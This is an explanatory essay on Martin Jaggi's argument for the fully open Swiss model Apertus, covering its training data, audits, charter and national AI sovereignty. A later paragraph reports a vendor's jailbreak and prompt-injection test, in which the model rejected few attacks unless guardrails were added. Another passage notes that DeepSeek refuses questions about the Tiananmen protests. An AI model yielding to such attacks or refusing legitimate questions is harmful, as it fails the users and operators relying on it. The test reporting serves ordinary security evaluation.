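# Martin Jaggi's case for open, sovereign, public-interest AI

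## Who is Martin Jaggi, and what is he arguing for?

Martin Jaggi is an associate professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he runs the Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory. He is one of three researchers who lead Apertus, a large language model that Swiss public institutions released free of charge in September 2025, along with the code and data behind it. In interviews and press statements since March 2025, he has argued that people should have AI they can inspect, change and run on their own machines, so they do not have to depend on a few American and Chinese companies.

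His position is part of a wider dispute over who should build AI and on what terms. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly sell access to those models and keep their workings secret. Jaggi and others want public-interest AI as an alternative, meaning systems built for general benefit, usually with public money, and open to everyone. Sanders and Schneier (2026), early advocates of the idea, called Apertus "the world's most advanced public AI model" in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, but put the leading commercial models well ahead of it.

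### His research and his part in Apertus

Jaggi studied mathematics at ETH Zurich, EPFL's sister institution, and earned his doctorate there in 2011 in machine learning and optimization, the mathematics of adjusting a model to reduce its errors. He then held research posts in Zurich, Berkeley and Paris, according to his EPFL staff page, *Martin Jaggi*.

One line of his laboratory's research is federated learning, which lets institutions such as hospitals train a model together without sharing their records. A single hospital may hold too few patient records to train a good model, and privacy law stops it from pooling them with others. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them and returns a merged model for the next round. In a decentralized variant, the hospitals exchange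 the changes directly, and the server only puts them in touch with one another. EPFL's *Dimitris N. Chorafas Foundation Award 2021* (2021) honoured Sai Praneeth Karimireddy for a thesis, supervised by Jaggi, on this kind of training.

Some of the reasoning behind this research resembles Jaggi's later case for Apertus. In *DISCO*, Vignoud, Rousset and colleagues (2025), with Jaggi as last author, describe free software from EPFL that lets people with no programming skills train a model together in a web browser. They warn that when data is hard to access, accurate models go to those with the resources to get round the obstacles. They also object that a central server gives whoever runs it control of the finished model.

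Jaggi does not draw this connection in his statements about Apertus, and the two projects are nearly opposites technically. DISCO leaves private data with its owners, whereas the Apertus team gathered public text and trained on one supercomputer. A closer link is C4DT's *Sovereign Multilingual AI* project, which his laboratory ran from March to November 2025 with armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. It dealt with models that institutions can host themselves, with open training data and a better command of the languages used in Switzerland.

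Jaggi leads Apertus with Antoine Bosselut, who heads EPFL's natural language processing laboratory, and Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich. *Apertus*, the model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists the three as "Leads". Four of the doctoral students on Jaggi's staff page belong to the report's core team, including the first two people it names. Jaggi also sits on the steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme that EPFL and ETH Zurich launched in December 2023 and within which they develop Apertus. All three speak for the project in public. Schlag, for instance, described Apertus as "built for the public good".

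### What a model is made of, and how much of it a developer can release

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next and adding one. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. These numbers start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish. Developers then train it on an enormous collection of text, called the training data. An algorithm compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of comparisons, the weights encode a good deal of grammar and fact. A shorter round of training then teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions.

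Anyone who has a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without its maker, or train it further on their own text. But the weights are only numbers, and nobody can tell from them which books, websites or private records went into the training. So a developer decides separately whether to release the weights and whether to disclose the data, which leads to the usual three degrees of openness.

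The owner of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, withholds the weights, training code and training data. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, lets anyone download the weights but does not release the training data. Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* compared DeepSeek, another Chinese open-weight model, to a dish that a chef prepares in full view without telling anyone what went into the sauce. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and enough of its data, or of the recipe for assembling the data, for others to reproduce the model. Apertus is fully open, and so is OLMo, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

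| What an outsider can do | Closed (Claude) | Open-weight (Qwen) | Fully open (Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put questions to it | Yes, through a service the owner controls | Yes | Yes |
| Run it on their own hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapt it by further training | Only as far as the owner allows | Yes | Yes |
| Find out what text it learned from | No | No, or only in outline | Yes |
| Rebuild it from the beginning | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

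Jaggi usually says "open source" where the table has "fully open". In an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m, some months before the July 2026 update, he said that a model is open-weight if its developers release only the weights, and open source only if they also release the training data. He added that Apertus was the only modern model of its size to meet that test. The qualification about size matters because the largest OLMo model that Sanders and Schneier counted had 32 billion parameters, less than half as many as the larger Apertus. He also conceded that Apertus is no different from an open-weight model in accessibility, adaptability and practical use, so the two differ only in the last two rows of the table.

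### Apertus from announcement to version 1.5

In March 2025, before the model had a name, Jaggi told EPFL's magazine in *Switzerland and AI* that it would be multilingual and transparent, and would suit Swiss institutions better than existing models. He said English made up around 90% of the data behind Meta's Llama, while his team was training on more than 1,000 languages. He was also encouraged by DeepSeek's success, which suggested to him that a good model did not require the resources of a multinational.

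The formal announcement came in July 2025, the same week that some 50 groups working on open models and trustworthy AI met in Geneva. In EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*, Jaggi contrasted "full openness" with commercial development "behind closed doors", and hoped that openness would drive innovation in Switzerland and Europe and attract talent. The institutions first promised "fluency" in over 1,000 languages, but later corrected the English text to "capability". The change was sensible, because the figure is the number of languages in the training data and doesn't measure how well the model handles each one.

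On 2 September 2025 EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the model under the name Apertus, Latin for "open". It came in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that permits commercial use. According to the launch statement, EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), with 40% of the data in languages other than English. The developers used only publicly available text and excluded websites that had opted out.

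They trained it on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer in Lugano with about 11,000 Nvidia chips. According to slides by Schlag (2026), training the 70-billion-parameter model took three months on 4,096 of those chips. He told Sanders and Schneier that the final run took 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour), twice what EPFL had forecast in March, and that experiments brought the total to perhaps 10 million. Sanders and Schneier estimated that this much computing would cost between 36 and 100 million dollars at commercial prices. About 20 researchers spent most of their time on the project over six months, and some 80 others contributed less. The project was large for a university but small for the industry, where Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba were already building models of roughly this size in 2023.

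At the launch, Jaggi said the aim was to provide "a blueprint" for developing a trustworthy, sovereign and inclusive AI model. By that standard, Apertus succeeds if other groups can follow its published method, which remains useful even when other models outperform Apertus. So far, outsiders have mostly adapted the finished model, which is easier than repeating the method. The national programme AI Singapore, for example, used Apertus as the base for one version of its Southeast Asian model SEA-LION. Its Leslie Teo said in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the* (2026) that the team wanted to know exactly what data the developers had used and how they had trained the model. A year after the launch, users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, and Jaggi told ti&m that the team cannot fully track who runs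 an open model.

Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, months after the spring date that Schlag had given Sanders and Schneier. In EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Jaggi described it as an extension of the first model, with new abilities and changes based on users' feedback. It accepts images and audio as well as text, and is better at reasoning and using outside tools such as web search. The organisers of Hack Apertus, a series of programming events around the model, say it can take in up to 262,000 tokens at a time.

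The release date of version 2 is less settled. Jaggi told ti&m that the team would release a completely new base model "toward the end of the year", with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Swissinfo reported in September 2026 that the official roadmap lists Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Jaggi was probably describing the same model, in which case its release has been delayed.

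### The case he makes

In *Switzerland and AI*, an interview that the financial-industry network Qorus published on 5 May 2026, Jaggi said that AI counts as a revolution because it transforms how societies work and how people behave. Asked about executives who treat it as a magic tool, he said its abilities are "jagged": superhuman in several areas, including mathematics and software engineering, but liable to fail at things people find easy. He therefore wants careful measurement of what models can and cannot do as they evolve, and practical ways for humans to oversee them. Qorus has made only the interview's first two answers public, and neither links oversight to openness. Outsiders can test a closed model's abilities through its owner's service, so the argument for releasing weights and data has to rest on other grounds. Jaggi has given four such grounds elsewhere, and each can be accepted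 or rejected independently of the others.

Jaggi claims that people have better reason to trust a model when they can see how its developers made it. He told ti&m that Claude and ChatGPT are "black boxes developed behind closed doors", whereas Apertus is "not quite as powerful" but is traceable and therefore suits sensitive work such as public administration. His premise, stated in March 2025, is that models inherit all their strengths and weaknesses from the training data. If that is right, releasing the weights alone is not enough to give people this reason for trust, and developers must make the whole model open, including its training data.

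Jaggi argues that anyone should be able to study a model and build on it "without asking permission", as he put it in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. He told ti&m that more than 100 scientific publications already drew on Apertus. Schlag goes further, saying in the July 2025 announcement that fully open models are "necessary" for research on the risks of AI.

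Jaggi also asks who decides the values a model follows when it answers a contested question or refuses a request. "Individual commercial providers should not decide this on their own," he told ti&m. He wants the values of much broader parts of the population to count, after a public discussion of how AI works and its risks, and he hopes Apertus can contribute to that discussion. He does not explain how the discussion would lead to decisions about a model. Even when weights and data are published, somebody still has to choose what the model is trained to do. Apertus's developers made that choice themselves by writing an eleven-article charter of Swiss civic principles. They then surveyed about 140 residents, who largely agreed with it. Sanders and Schneier, who admire the project, point out that its scientists deliberately keep it apart from political institutions, and so from the public oversight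 that a water or power utility would face.

His last claim is about AI sovereignty, the ability of a country or institution to use and shape AI without another party being able to cut it off or dictate terms. He argues that an organisation that hosts Apertus itself keeps control of its data and need not rely on providers in the United States or China. In the statement about Current AI, he looked forward to a set of AI tools that "no single company or country owns". An organisation can get much of this independence from any downloadable model, including a Chinese one, because it can host a model once it has the weights.

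Jaggi presents Apertus as an alternative to commercial systems. In these interviews and statements, he does not call for banning closed models or putting all AI under state ownership, but he objects to companies setting a model's values on their own. He also works with private firms. In September 2026 Proton, a Swiss company known for its privacy services, added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo, and agreed to pass on feedback from users who volunteer it. In *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), Jaggi welcomed the arrangement because it lets "a broader community" help improve the model.

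## Does publishing everything make an AI model more trustworthy?

In October 2026 Jaggi told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that there are two benchmarks for a model, its performance and the trust people have in it. "We're trying to build trust through complete transparency," he said, in remarks published in English in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* (2026). He had made the same case to ti&m when he contrasted Apertus with commercial "black boxes". His case rests on the premise that a model's strengths and weaknesses come from its training data.

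Full openness lets outsiders check how the Apertus team made its model, but it helps much less with the question most users have, which is whether to believe the model's answers.

### What an auditor can check

A newspaper may want to know whether a model learned from its articles. If only the model's weights are public, the newspaper can type in the opening of an article and see whether the model recites the rest. If it doesn't, that proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. With Apertus, the newspaper can look for its articles in the training data.

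In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) describe a search index they built that covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus. It finds near matches as well as exact ones, which helps because copies of a text on the web often differ slightly. They used it to look for slurs in several languages and for the names of chemical weapons. In their view, examining the data is the only reliable way to make an open-weight model safe, because anyone who has the weights can undo later safety training.

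Outsiders can also check how a developer handled opt-outs. A website uses a file called robots.txt to state which automated crawlers may copy its pages. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version from the day of the crawl, so a publisher who objected in 2024 may still find its pages in a copy of the web from 2019. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied objections retroactively. They listed the million English and the million non-English domains that contributed the most text and fetched each one's robots.txt file as of January 2025. They then went through all the crawls from 2013 to 2024 and deleted whatever those files blocked. This removed about 8% of their English data and 4% of their non-English data.

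The team published the code for this filter, so a publisher can rerun it on its own domain and also see the filter's gaps. Smaller sites outside the two lists got no retroactive check, and the team treated a missing robots.txt file as consent. A closed lab's filter could have the same gaps without any outsider knowing.

The team's software removes only some kinds of personal data. It finds email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers by their patterns and replaces them with neutral markers, but it does not look for names, phone numbers or street addresses. The team also left mathematical text and computer code unfiltered because the patterns produced too many false matches there. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the filtering when they write, in the technical report on Apertus 1.5, that the first version's pipeline "removed personally identifiable information".

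If a model shows a bias, an auditor with the training data can count how often, say, texts about engineers refer to men. This count can only show a correlation. To show that the imbalance causes the bias, the auditor would have to change the data and train another model, probably a small one. The auditor can get a clue with less computation by comparing saved versions of the original model. Xu and colleagues released Apertus 1.5 as it stood after each main stage of training, so an auditor can ask each version the same question and find the stage at which the answer changed.

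Outsiders can also repeat part of the training to test their own methods against the original, as the Apertus team did with OLMo 2. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used their own method to train models on the exact data from the first 20,000 steps of OLMo 2's training. Their 1-billion-parameter model matched OLMo's error rate with 46% fewer tokens, and their 7-billion-parameter model did so with 30% fewer. Because the text was identical, the difference had to come from the method. The comparison would have been impossible if the Allen Institute had released only OLMo's weights. Repeating all of Apertus's training would be much harder, because the final run took 6 million GPU hours.

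### How well Apertus avoids reciting its training data

A model that repeats long passages word for word can infringe copyright or reveal private information. To prevent this, the team changed the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. They used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

L = −(1/|G|) · Σ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

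Here P is the probability the model assigns to the token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the objective and 0 if the program skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. If every Gᵢ were 1, this would be the ordinary objective. The Apertus team skipped about one token in 50, or about 0.3 trillion tokens.

The program chooses which tokens to skip by a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each one. A passage that appears a hundred times in the data has the same gaps every time, so the model never learns what fills them. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess at each gap and soon diverges from the original.

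To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. After training, they gave Apertus the beginning of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it produced with the real ones. On their main score, where 0 is the minimum and 1 is a perfect match, Apertus scored about 0.18 however often the passage had appeared in the training data, roughly the same as for books they had not planted.

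This result had a possible flaw. When the model always picked the most likely next token, it tended to fall into repetitive loops, and repetitive text scores low whether or not the model has memorized anything. So the team repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The text became about as varied as the originals, and the score stayed the same.

The method failed on 22 of the 10,672 passages, and the model reproduced those 22 closely. All of them came from widely copied works, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web holds many copies of these works with different line breaks, and a single extra line break changes the calculation that places the gaps, so the words missing from one copy were present in another. The same weakness presumably applies to song lyrics or news stories that many sites reprint, which matter more for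 copyright than Keats's poems do.

This is the best evidence in the Apertus record for Jaggi's argument. The team made a specific claim, tested it with passages whose frequency they controlled, and reported where it failed. They also published the planted passages, so others can repeat the test. Someone with only a model's weights can try to make it recite a text, but cannot tell how often the text appeared in training.

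### What researchers gain

AI Singapore chose Apertus for its openness but has not made openness a condition of its work. According to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), AI Singapore's SEA-LION project has also adapted other models.

The case for publishing the whole record is stronger in medicine, since a hospital may have to account for the advice its software gives. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, which the EPFL AI Center calls the first fully open framework for building medical language models. With a fully open base, a reviewer can trace the finished medical model back to the original web pages, rather than examining only the medical training added at the end, as with an open-weight base.

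A medical model can be open to audit and still be poor. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) includes scores on three general tests, covering knowledge, science questions and following instructions. After medical training, the average for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus fell from 54.1 to 40.7, and its score for following instructions fell from 64.7 to 41.0. Openness can't explain the drop, because the average for Google's open-weight Gemma also fell, from 66.9 to 59.4, while that of the fully open OLMo 2 rose slightly, from 55.2 to 56.9. These tests don't measure medical skill, but a doctor would want to know that a model had become much worse at following instructions. That decline showed up in ordinary testing, which doesn't require access to training data.

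### Who decides the model's values

Jaggi told ti&m that aligning AI with human values "still poses a major problem". The Apertus team's answer is the Swiss AI Charter, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues based on what they regard as Switzerland's constitutional values, such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. The charter has 11 articles, and Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and forbids the model "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking".

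The team used a version of Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers published in 2022. They collected about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects and had several models write answers. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 9 on how well it complied with the charter. The team then trained Apertus to favour the kind of answer that scored well.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did the marking, so tens of thousands of judgements about what Swiss principles require came from a Chinese company's open-weight model. Outsiders can read its instructions and run it again, but they cannot trace its judgements back to their source, which Jaggi wants people to be able to do. The team checked the marks by having Qwen make a good answer progressively worse and seeing whether the marks fell. That is a reasonable test of whether Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but it reveals little about whether Qwen's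 marks reflect neutrality as a Swiss voter understands it.

After writing the charter, the team also recruited 163 Swiss residents, of whom about 88% passed an attention check, and asked how far chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral replies, 97.3% were favourable. Even the least popular article, on educating people without giving licensed professional advice, got 92.6%. These high figures partly reflect the questions. Hardly anyone will object to "clear, accurate, and useful responses", and respondents did not have to say what a model should do when two good principles conflict. Asked to rank the articles, respondents put knowledge and sound reasoning first, and placed collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognisably Swiss of the 11, among the less important.

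By Jaggi's own standard this is a start, but a survey about a finished text falls well short of the public discussion he wants. The team says it plans to let other institutions and communities revise the charter. In March 2025, EPFL's magazine announced a citizens' assembly that looks closer to what he has in mind. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland would spend four days discussing AI and then publish a report. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, wanted their views to inform its research. But the assembly's subject was AI in general, and its organisers did not ask it to write rules for Apertus.

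A closed lab can publish a charter without publishing its model. With full openness, a canton or newspaper that dislikes an article of the charter can rewrite it and repeat the charter training with the team's own code. Outsiders can also see how far the developers follow their own charter. Xu and colleagues describe a separate stage of training on the charter for version 1.5, but only the smaller of the two models went through it.

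### Where inspection stops helping

Even complete knowledge of a model's training data would not explain why it gave a particular answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the same billions of weights, so each document's small effect is mixed with the effects of all the others. A search of the data can find every page about a medicine without showing which of them, if any, led the model to recommend the wrong dose.

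The data behind fully open models is also so large that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues call it "all but inscrutable" to most scientists. They needed the Alps supercomputer to index a little over half of it. All four are listed as contributors to the first Apertus report, so this large audit came from people close to the project, using the machine that had trained the model.

Most users will have to rely on someone else to check the published data. The Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, and its editor Samuel Hufschmid told the EPFL AI Center, "With Apertus, we know what we're building on." That attitude is sensible only if competent outsiders actually inspect the data, as they do the code of widely used open-source software.

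Inspection has not rid Apertus of prejudice either. For *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (2025), Swissinfo reporters asked it to describe a single engineer who plays video games, and it produced a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. For a cleaner who has three children and loves cooking, it produced a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. These few answers cannot show how often the model stereotypes people, but they resembled ChatGPT's answers to the reporters.

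Openness does help explain how this could happen. The Apertus team trained filters to recognise abusive text, including text hostile to people because of their gender, and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. An ordinary article about a male engineer would pass these filters. Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, told Swissinfo that the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity. Bianca Prietl, who teaches gender studies at the University of Basel, replied that transparent data is not enough and that developers should deal with bias from the beginning. She is right that somebody has to act on what people find in the data.

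The pattern is similar for security. LatticeFlow AI's *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?* reports a launch-day test of Apertus using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) and prompt injections (hidden instructions in the material a model reads). On its own, the model rejected at most 21.2% of the attacks, which LatticeFlow considers typical of open models. With guardrails, separate programs that screen what goes in and out, the figure rose to as much as 99%. LatticeFlow sells AI evaluation and governance tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and "up to" figures give only a product's best result. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a user's safety depends heavily on the guardrails the operator adds. Several of those LatticeFlow tested were closed commercial products.

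Trust also depends on accuracy. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Its main criterion is faithfulness, meaning that the sources given to the model support every part of an answer. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Swissinfo that version 1.5 declines to answer more readily when it lacks information, but still lags behind commercial models on faithfulness. He said Liip had not yet used Apertus in client projects. A resident asking about rubbish collection can reasonably trust a closed model more than an open one if only the closed model sticks to the city's website.

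### Terms of use and outside evaluators

Anyone who downloads Apertus from Hugging Face must first accept a usage policy. This caused an argument on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Commenters objected that the policy adds duties that are not in the model's Apache 2.0 licence. One clause obliges users to defend ETH Zurich and EPFL against any third-party claims arising from their use of the model. The discussion is not a ruling by the Initiative, but it shows that not everyone considers releasing the training data, Jaggi's test of "open source", sufficient.

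The policy also shows how hard it is to correct a mistake after release. People can ask the developers to delete their personal data, but the developers cannot delete it from copies of the model on other people's computers. Instead, they promise to supply a file that filters such data out of the model's answers, and "strongly advise" users to apply it every six months. As one commenter pointed out, someone who receives Apertus from another user under the Apache licence never has to accept the policy. Xu and colleagues kept the sign-up step for version 1.5, partly so that they can send updates to those who run the model.

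Companies can also make closed models accountable by giving outside evaluators confidential access. These evaluators may see things that publishing a model does not reveal, such as how staff respond when it misbehaves in use. But the company chooses the evaluators and what they see, and it may limit what they can publish, so the public has to trust both the company and the evaluators. These limits matter less for testing whether a model resists attack, which hardly requires openness, and LatticeFlow included proprietary models in its comparison. Limited access is a bigger problem for copyright and personal data, because the people with the most reason to check are the millions whose text was used in training, and no company will give them all access.

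## Does a public Swiss model reduce dependence on US and Chinese companies?

Jaggi's argument for independence starts with where a model runs. When an official pastes a document into ChatGPT, the text goes to computers that OpenAI controls, and the service works only as long as OpenAI offers it. An organisation that downloads Apertus can run it on its own machines. It then keeps "full control over the data", Jaggi told ti&m, and needs no provider in the United States or China. He thinks this especially suits public bodies. The claim is about individual organisations, and any of them can check it by installing the model and disconnecting the server from the internet.

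Jaggi's colleague Antoine Bosselut went further than Jaggi did with ti&m. In remarks published by Swissinfo, he said in October 2026 that without a model like Apertus the Swiss would have "no control over the future of AI". He warned that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight or send users' data straight to the US government.

By then, the US Commerce Department had already forced a cut-off. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. Access returned about two weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day*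 (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

A Swiss office running either Apertus or Alibaba's Qwen on its own server would have noticed nothing. The episode is a good reason to keep a model in-house, which is Jaggi's point. It is weaker support for Bosselut's point, because it doesn't show that the model has to be Swiss.

### Which dependencies an open model removes

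An AI service needs chips, a computing centre, model weights, people who can train the next model, and an application for users. A foreign company or government can disrupt any of these, and Apertus helps with only some of them.

| Layer | What Apertus changes for Switzerland | Would a downloaded Qwen do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nothing, since Nvidia supplies them under US export rules | Yes, it changes nothing either |
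| Computing centre | Users can choose their own | Yes |
| Weights | Nobody can take back a downloaded copy | Yes |
| Training skill | Swiss institutions can train a successor | No |
| Applications | Little, until someone builds them | Yes |

The dependence on chips is the hardest to escape. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips. Swissinfo reported an estimate by the Swiss organisation CH++ that the planned quotas would have let Switzerland buy about 16,500 of the best chips between 2025 and 2027. All the country's companies and universities would have shared that total, which is about one and a half times the number of chips in the Alps supercomputer. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before the quotas took effect, but a later government could introduce a similar one.

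New export limits would harm future versions of Apertus more than the current one, because the chips already in Lugano would keep working. Alexander Ilic, head of ETH Zurich's AI Center, expects Switzerland to need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*.

In theCUBE Research's *Switzerland Built a Sovereign AI. Then Wired CHF 140M to Microsoft*, Amit Eyal Govrin objects that Apertus relies on American chips and hardware, and that Amazon's cloud service distributes it. Govrin's company sells help with self-hosted AI, so he has an interest in finding fault. He is right about the chips, but Amazon is only one way to get the model. Users can choose which computing centre runs it, though an office that rents an Amazon server gives up much of the independence Jaggi describes.

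### What Apertus adds to a downloaded foreign model

Since anyone can also host an open-weight model, the Swiss model has to offer something more to justify its cost. One advantage is that outsiders can search its training data. DeepSeek refuses to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A user with the weights can try to train that refusal away, but other biases that nobody has thought to test for are harder to find without the training data.

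A public Swiss model also frees Swiss users from a foreign company's release decisions. Alibaba could keep its next Qwen model closed, leaving users with a version that slowly goes out of date. EPFL and ETH Zurich decide whether to release new versions of Apertus. Users outside Switzerland still depend on a foreign institution, but they could use the published recipe to continue the work themselves if they could get several million GPU hours.

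The largest advantage may be learning how to train such a model. Thilo Stadelmann, a professor of AI at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, said in Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* that Apertus lets thousands of Swiss engineers learn how to build basic AI models. Until now, he said, only a few American and Chinese labs knew how.

"Thousands" may be optimistic. In February 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative held a summit in Lausanne for developers of open models. According to EPFL AI Center's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* (2026), participants said that research papers often leave out what matters most in practice, including exact settings and failed experiments. This knowledge tends to circulate in private channels. They also said that universities reward publications more than engineering. If they are right, much of the Swiss skill rests with the hundred or so people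 who worked on Apertus, and the country could lose it if enough of them left.

Commercial developers also learn from millions of users, which academic teams usually cannot do. Anchisi reports that Proton's assistant Lumo gives the Apertus team its first feedback from real-world use. Lumo's users don't host anything themselves, so they rely on Proton instead of OpenAI. Eamonn Maguire, Proton's director of AI, said that having a European AI "isn't enough" and that people will use it only if it is competitive.

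### Translating official documents in Ticino

Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton in southern Switzerland, offers the most detailed example of Apertus in government. Its officials translate documents, many of them confidential, between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. They may use online services such as DeepL, but sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first.

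The EPFL AI Center's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes the alternative, which the Apertus team announced in March 2026. The canton's IT centre installed AI chips and a translation tool based on the smaller Apertus model in its own data centre. The documents stay there, so officials no longer need to anonymise them.

Artificialy, a local company, built the tool by training Apertus further on translation data, ending with human translations and feedback. In the company's own tests, this raised the small Apertus model's score from 90% to 94%. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 92% and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4%. The comparison with Llama is not quite fair, because Artificialy gives no score for Llama after the same extra training. Still, the result suggests that a fairly small model, which is cheaper to run, can be good enough for one well-defined task.

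Ticino's case shows that self-hosting works, but it is poor evidence that Apertus reduces dependence on American or Chinese companies. DeepL is German, and Artificialy's tool previously ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The canton could also have kept its documents in-house with Mixtral.

Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the IT centre, said Apertus's openness was an important reason for the switch. He said the canton could be sure that the training data was not copyright-protected and that its owners had released it for AI training. The developers do not promise this. They used public web pages whose owners had not objected to crawlers, and many such pages are under copyright. Publishing the data did not prevent this serious misunderstanding, even in an office that chose the model for its openness.

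About 100 employees were due to test the tool first. Jaggi later told ti&m that the canton was using Apertus "productively", and Swissinfo reported that the migration office benefits most. Jaggi also mentioned pilots at the Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich. The web address he gave for the Zurich pilot belongs to ZüriCityGPT, the service in which Liip tested Apertus and found the model not yet ready for clients. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, knows of at least 70 outside deployments.

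### Money, maintenance and Microsoft

Some of the strongest doubts about Swiss AI sovereignty come from Jaggi's own university and the federal government, although neither was replying to him. Salathé, of the EPFL AI Center, told Swissinfo that control of the whole supply chain is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". Jaggi's position is consistent with this, because he promises organisations control of a model and their data and says nothing about Swiss-made chips. Salathé's point is a bigger problem for Bosselut, because a country that cannot buy chips cannot train new models.

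Salathé also said that sovereignty would need "much bigger investments". In the May 2026 presentation *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Salathé (2026) called Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world, but said it was far behind commercial models, partly for lack of resources.

Switzerland has spent around CHF 100 million on Alps and set aside another CHF 20 million through 2028 for the Swiss AI Initiative. Management and electricity cost about CHF 10 million more a year. Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing alone for Apertus would have cost more than CHF 20 million at commercial prices, so the Initiative's budget understates the public support for the model. Singapore has earmarked 1.6 billion dollars, but for many kinds of AI projects.

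Swissinfo's preview of 2026 still put the initiative's grant at CHF 20 million, but other research funding became tighter. The government wanted to cut research and innovation funding by 10% between 2027 and 2029, and parliament reduced the cut to 5%. According to EPFL's *SNSF and Innosuisse Fundings Reduced by 5% Instead of Planned 10%*, the Swiss National Science Foundation will lose CHF 65 million in 2027 and CHF 70 million in both 2028 and 2029. These cuts do not affect the initiative's grant, but they make a large increase look unlikely.

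A national AI Action Plan, which the organisation digitalswitzerland coordinates, has no new grants either, and no binding commitments, as Martel Innovate points out in *Switzerland's AI Roadmap* (2026). The plan does encourage the use of Apertus, especially in critical sectors, and proposes a research centre nicknamed "CERN for AI".

The Federal Chancellery, which coordinates the government's work, doubts that sovereign AI can last. A spokesperson told Swissinfo that sovereign AI requires continuous spending on infrastructure and staff. The spokesperson also said that open-source models such as Apertus offer no extra stability, because a worldwide community maintains them voluntarily and no single company or institution is responsible for them.

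That description fits many open-source projects better than Apertus, whose main developers work at EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS. The funding concern is more serious, since the initiative's current funding runs only through 2028. If the project ended, an office could keep using its copy of the model, whereas it would lose access to a closed model if the owner withdrew it. Jaggi also argues that a model's built-in knowledge matters less now that it can look up recent facts on the web. But the office would have to find someone else to fix faults, and its model would fall further behind newer ones each year.

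A different criticism concerns the government's own software purchases. Stadelmann sees a contradiction between talk of sovereignty and continued reliance on a few foreign companies. Swissinfo reports that the government will spend CHF 140 million on renewing its Microsoft licences, but that figure is a maximum. According to heise online's *Massive dependency*, the Federal Office for Buildings and Logistics ordered licences for 2025 to 2027 worth just under 93 million euros, with an option for another 58 million. At heise's exchange rate, the firm order is about CHF 88 million and the total with the option is about CHF 142 million.

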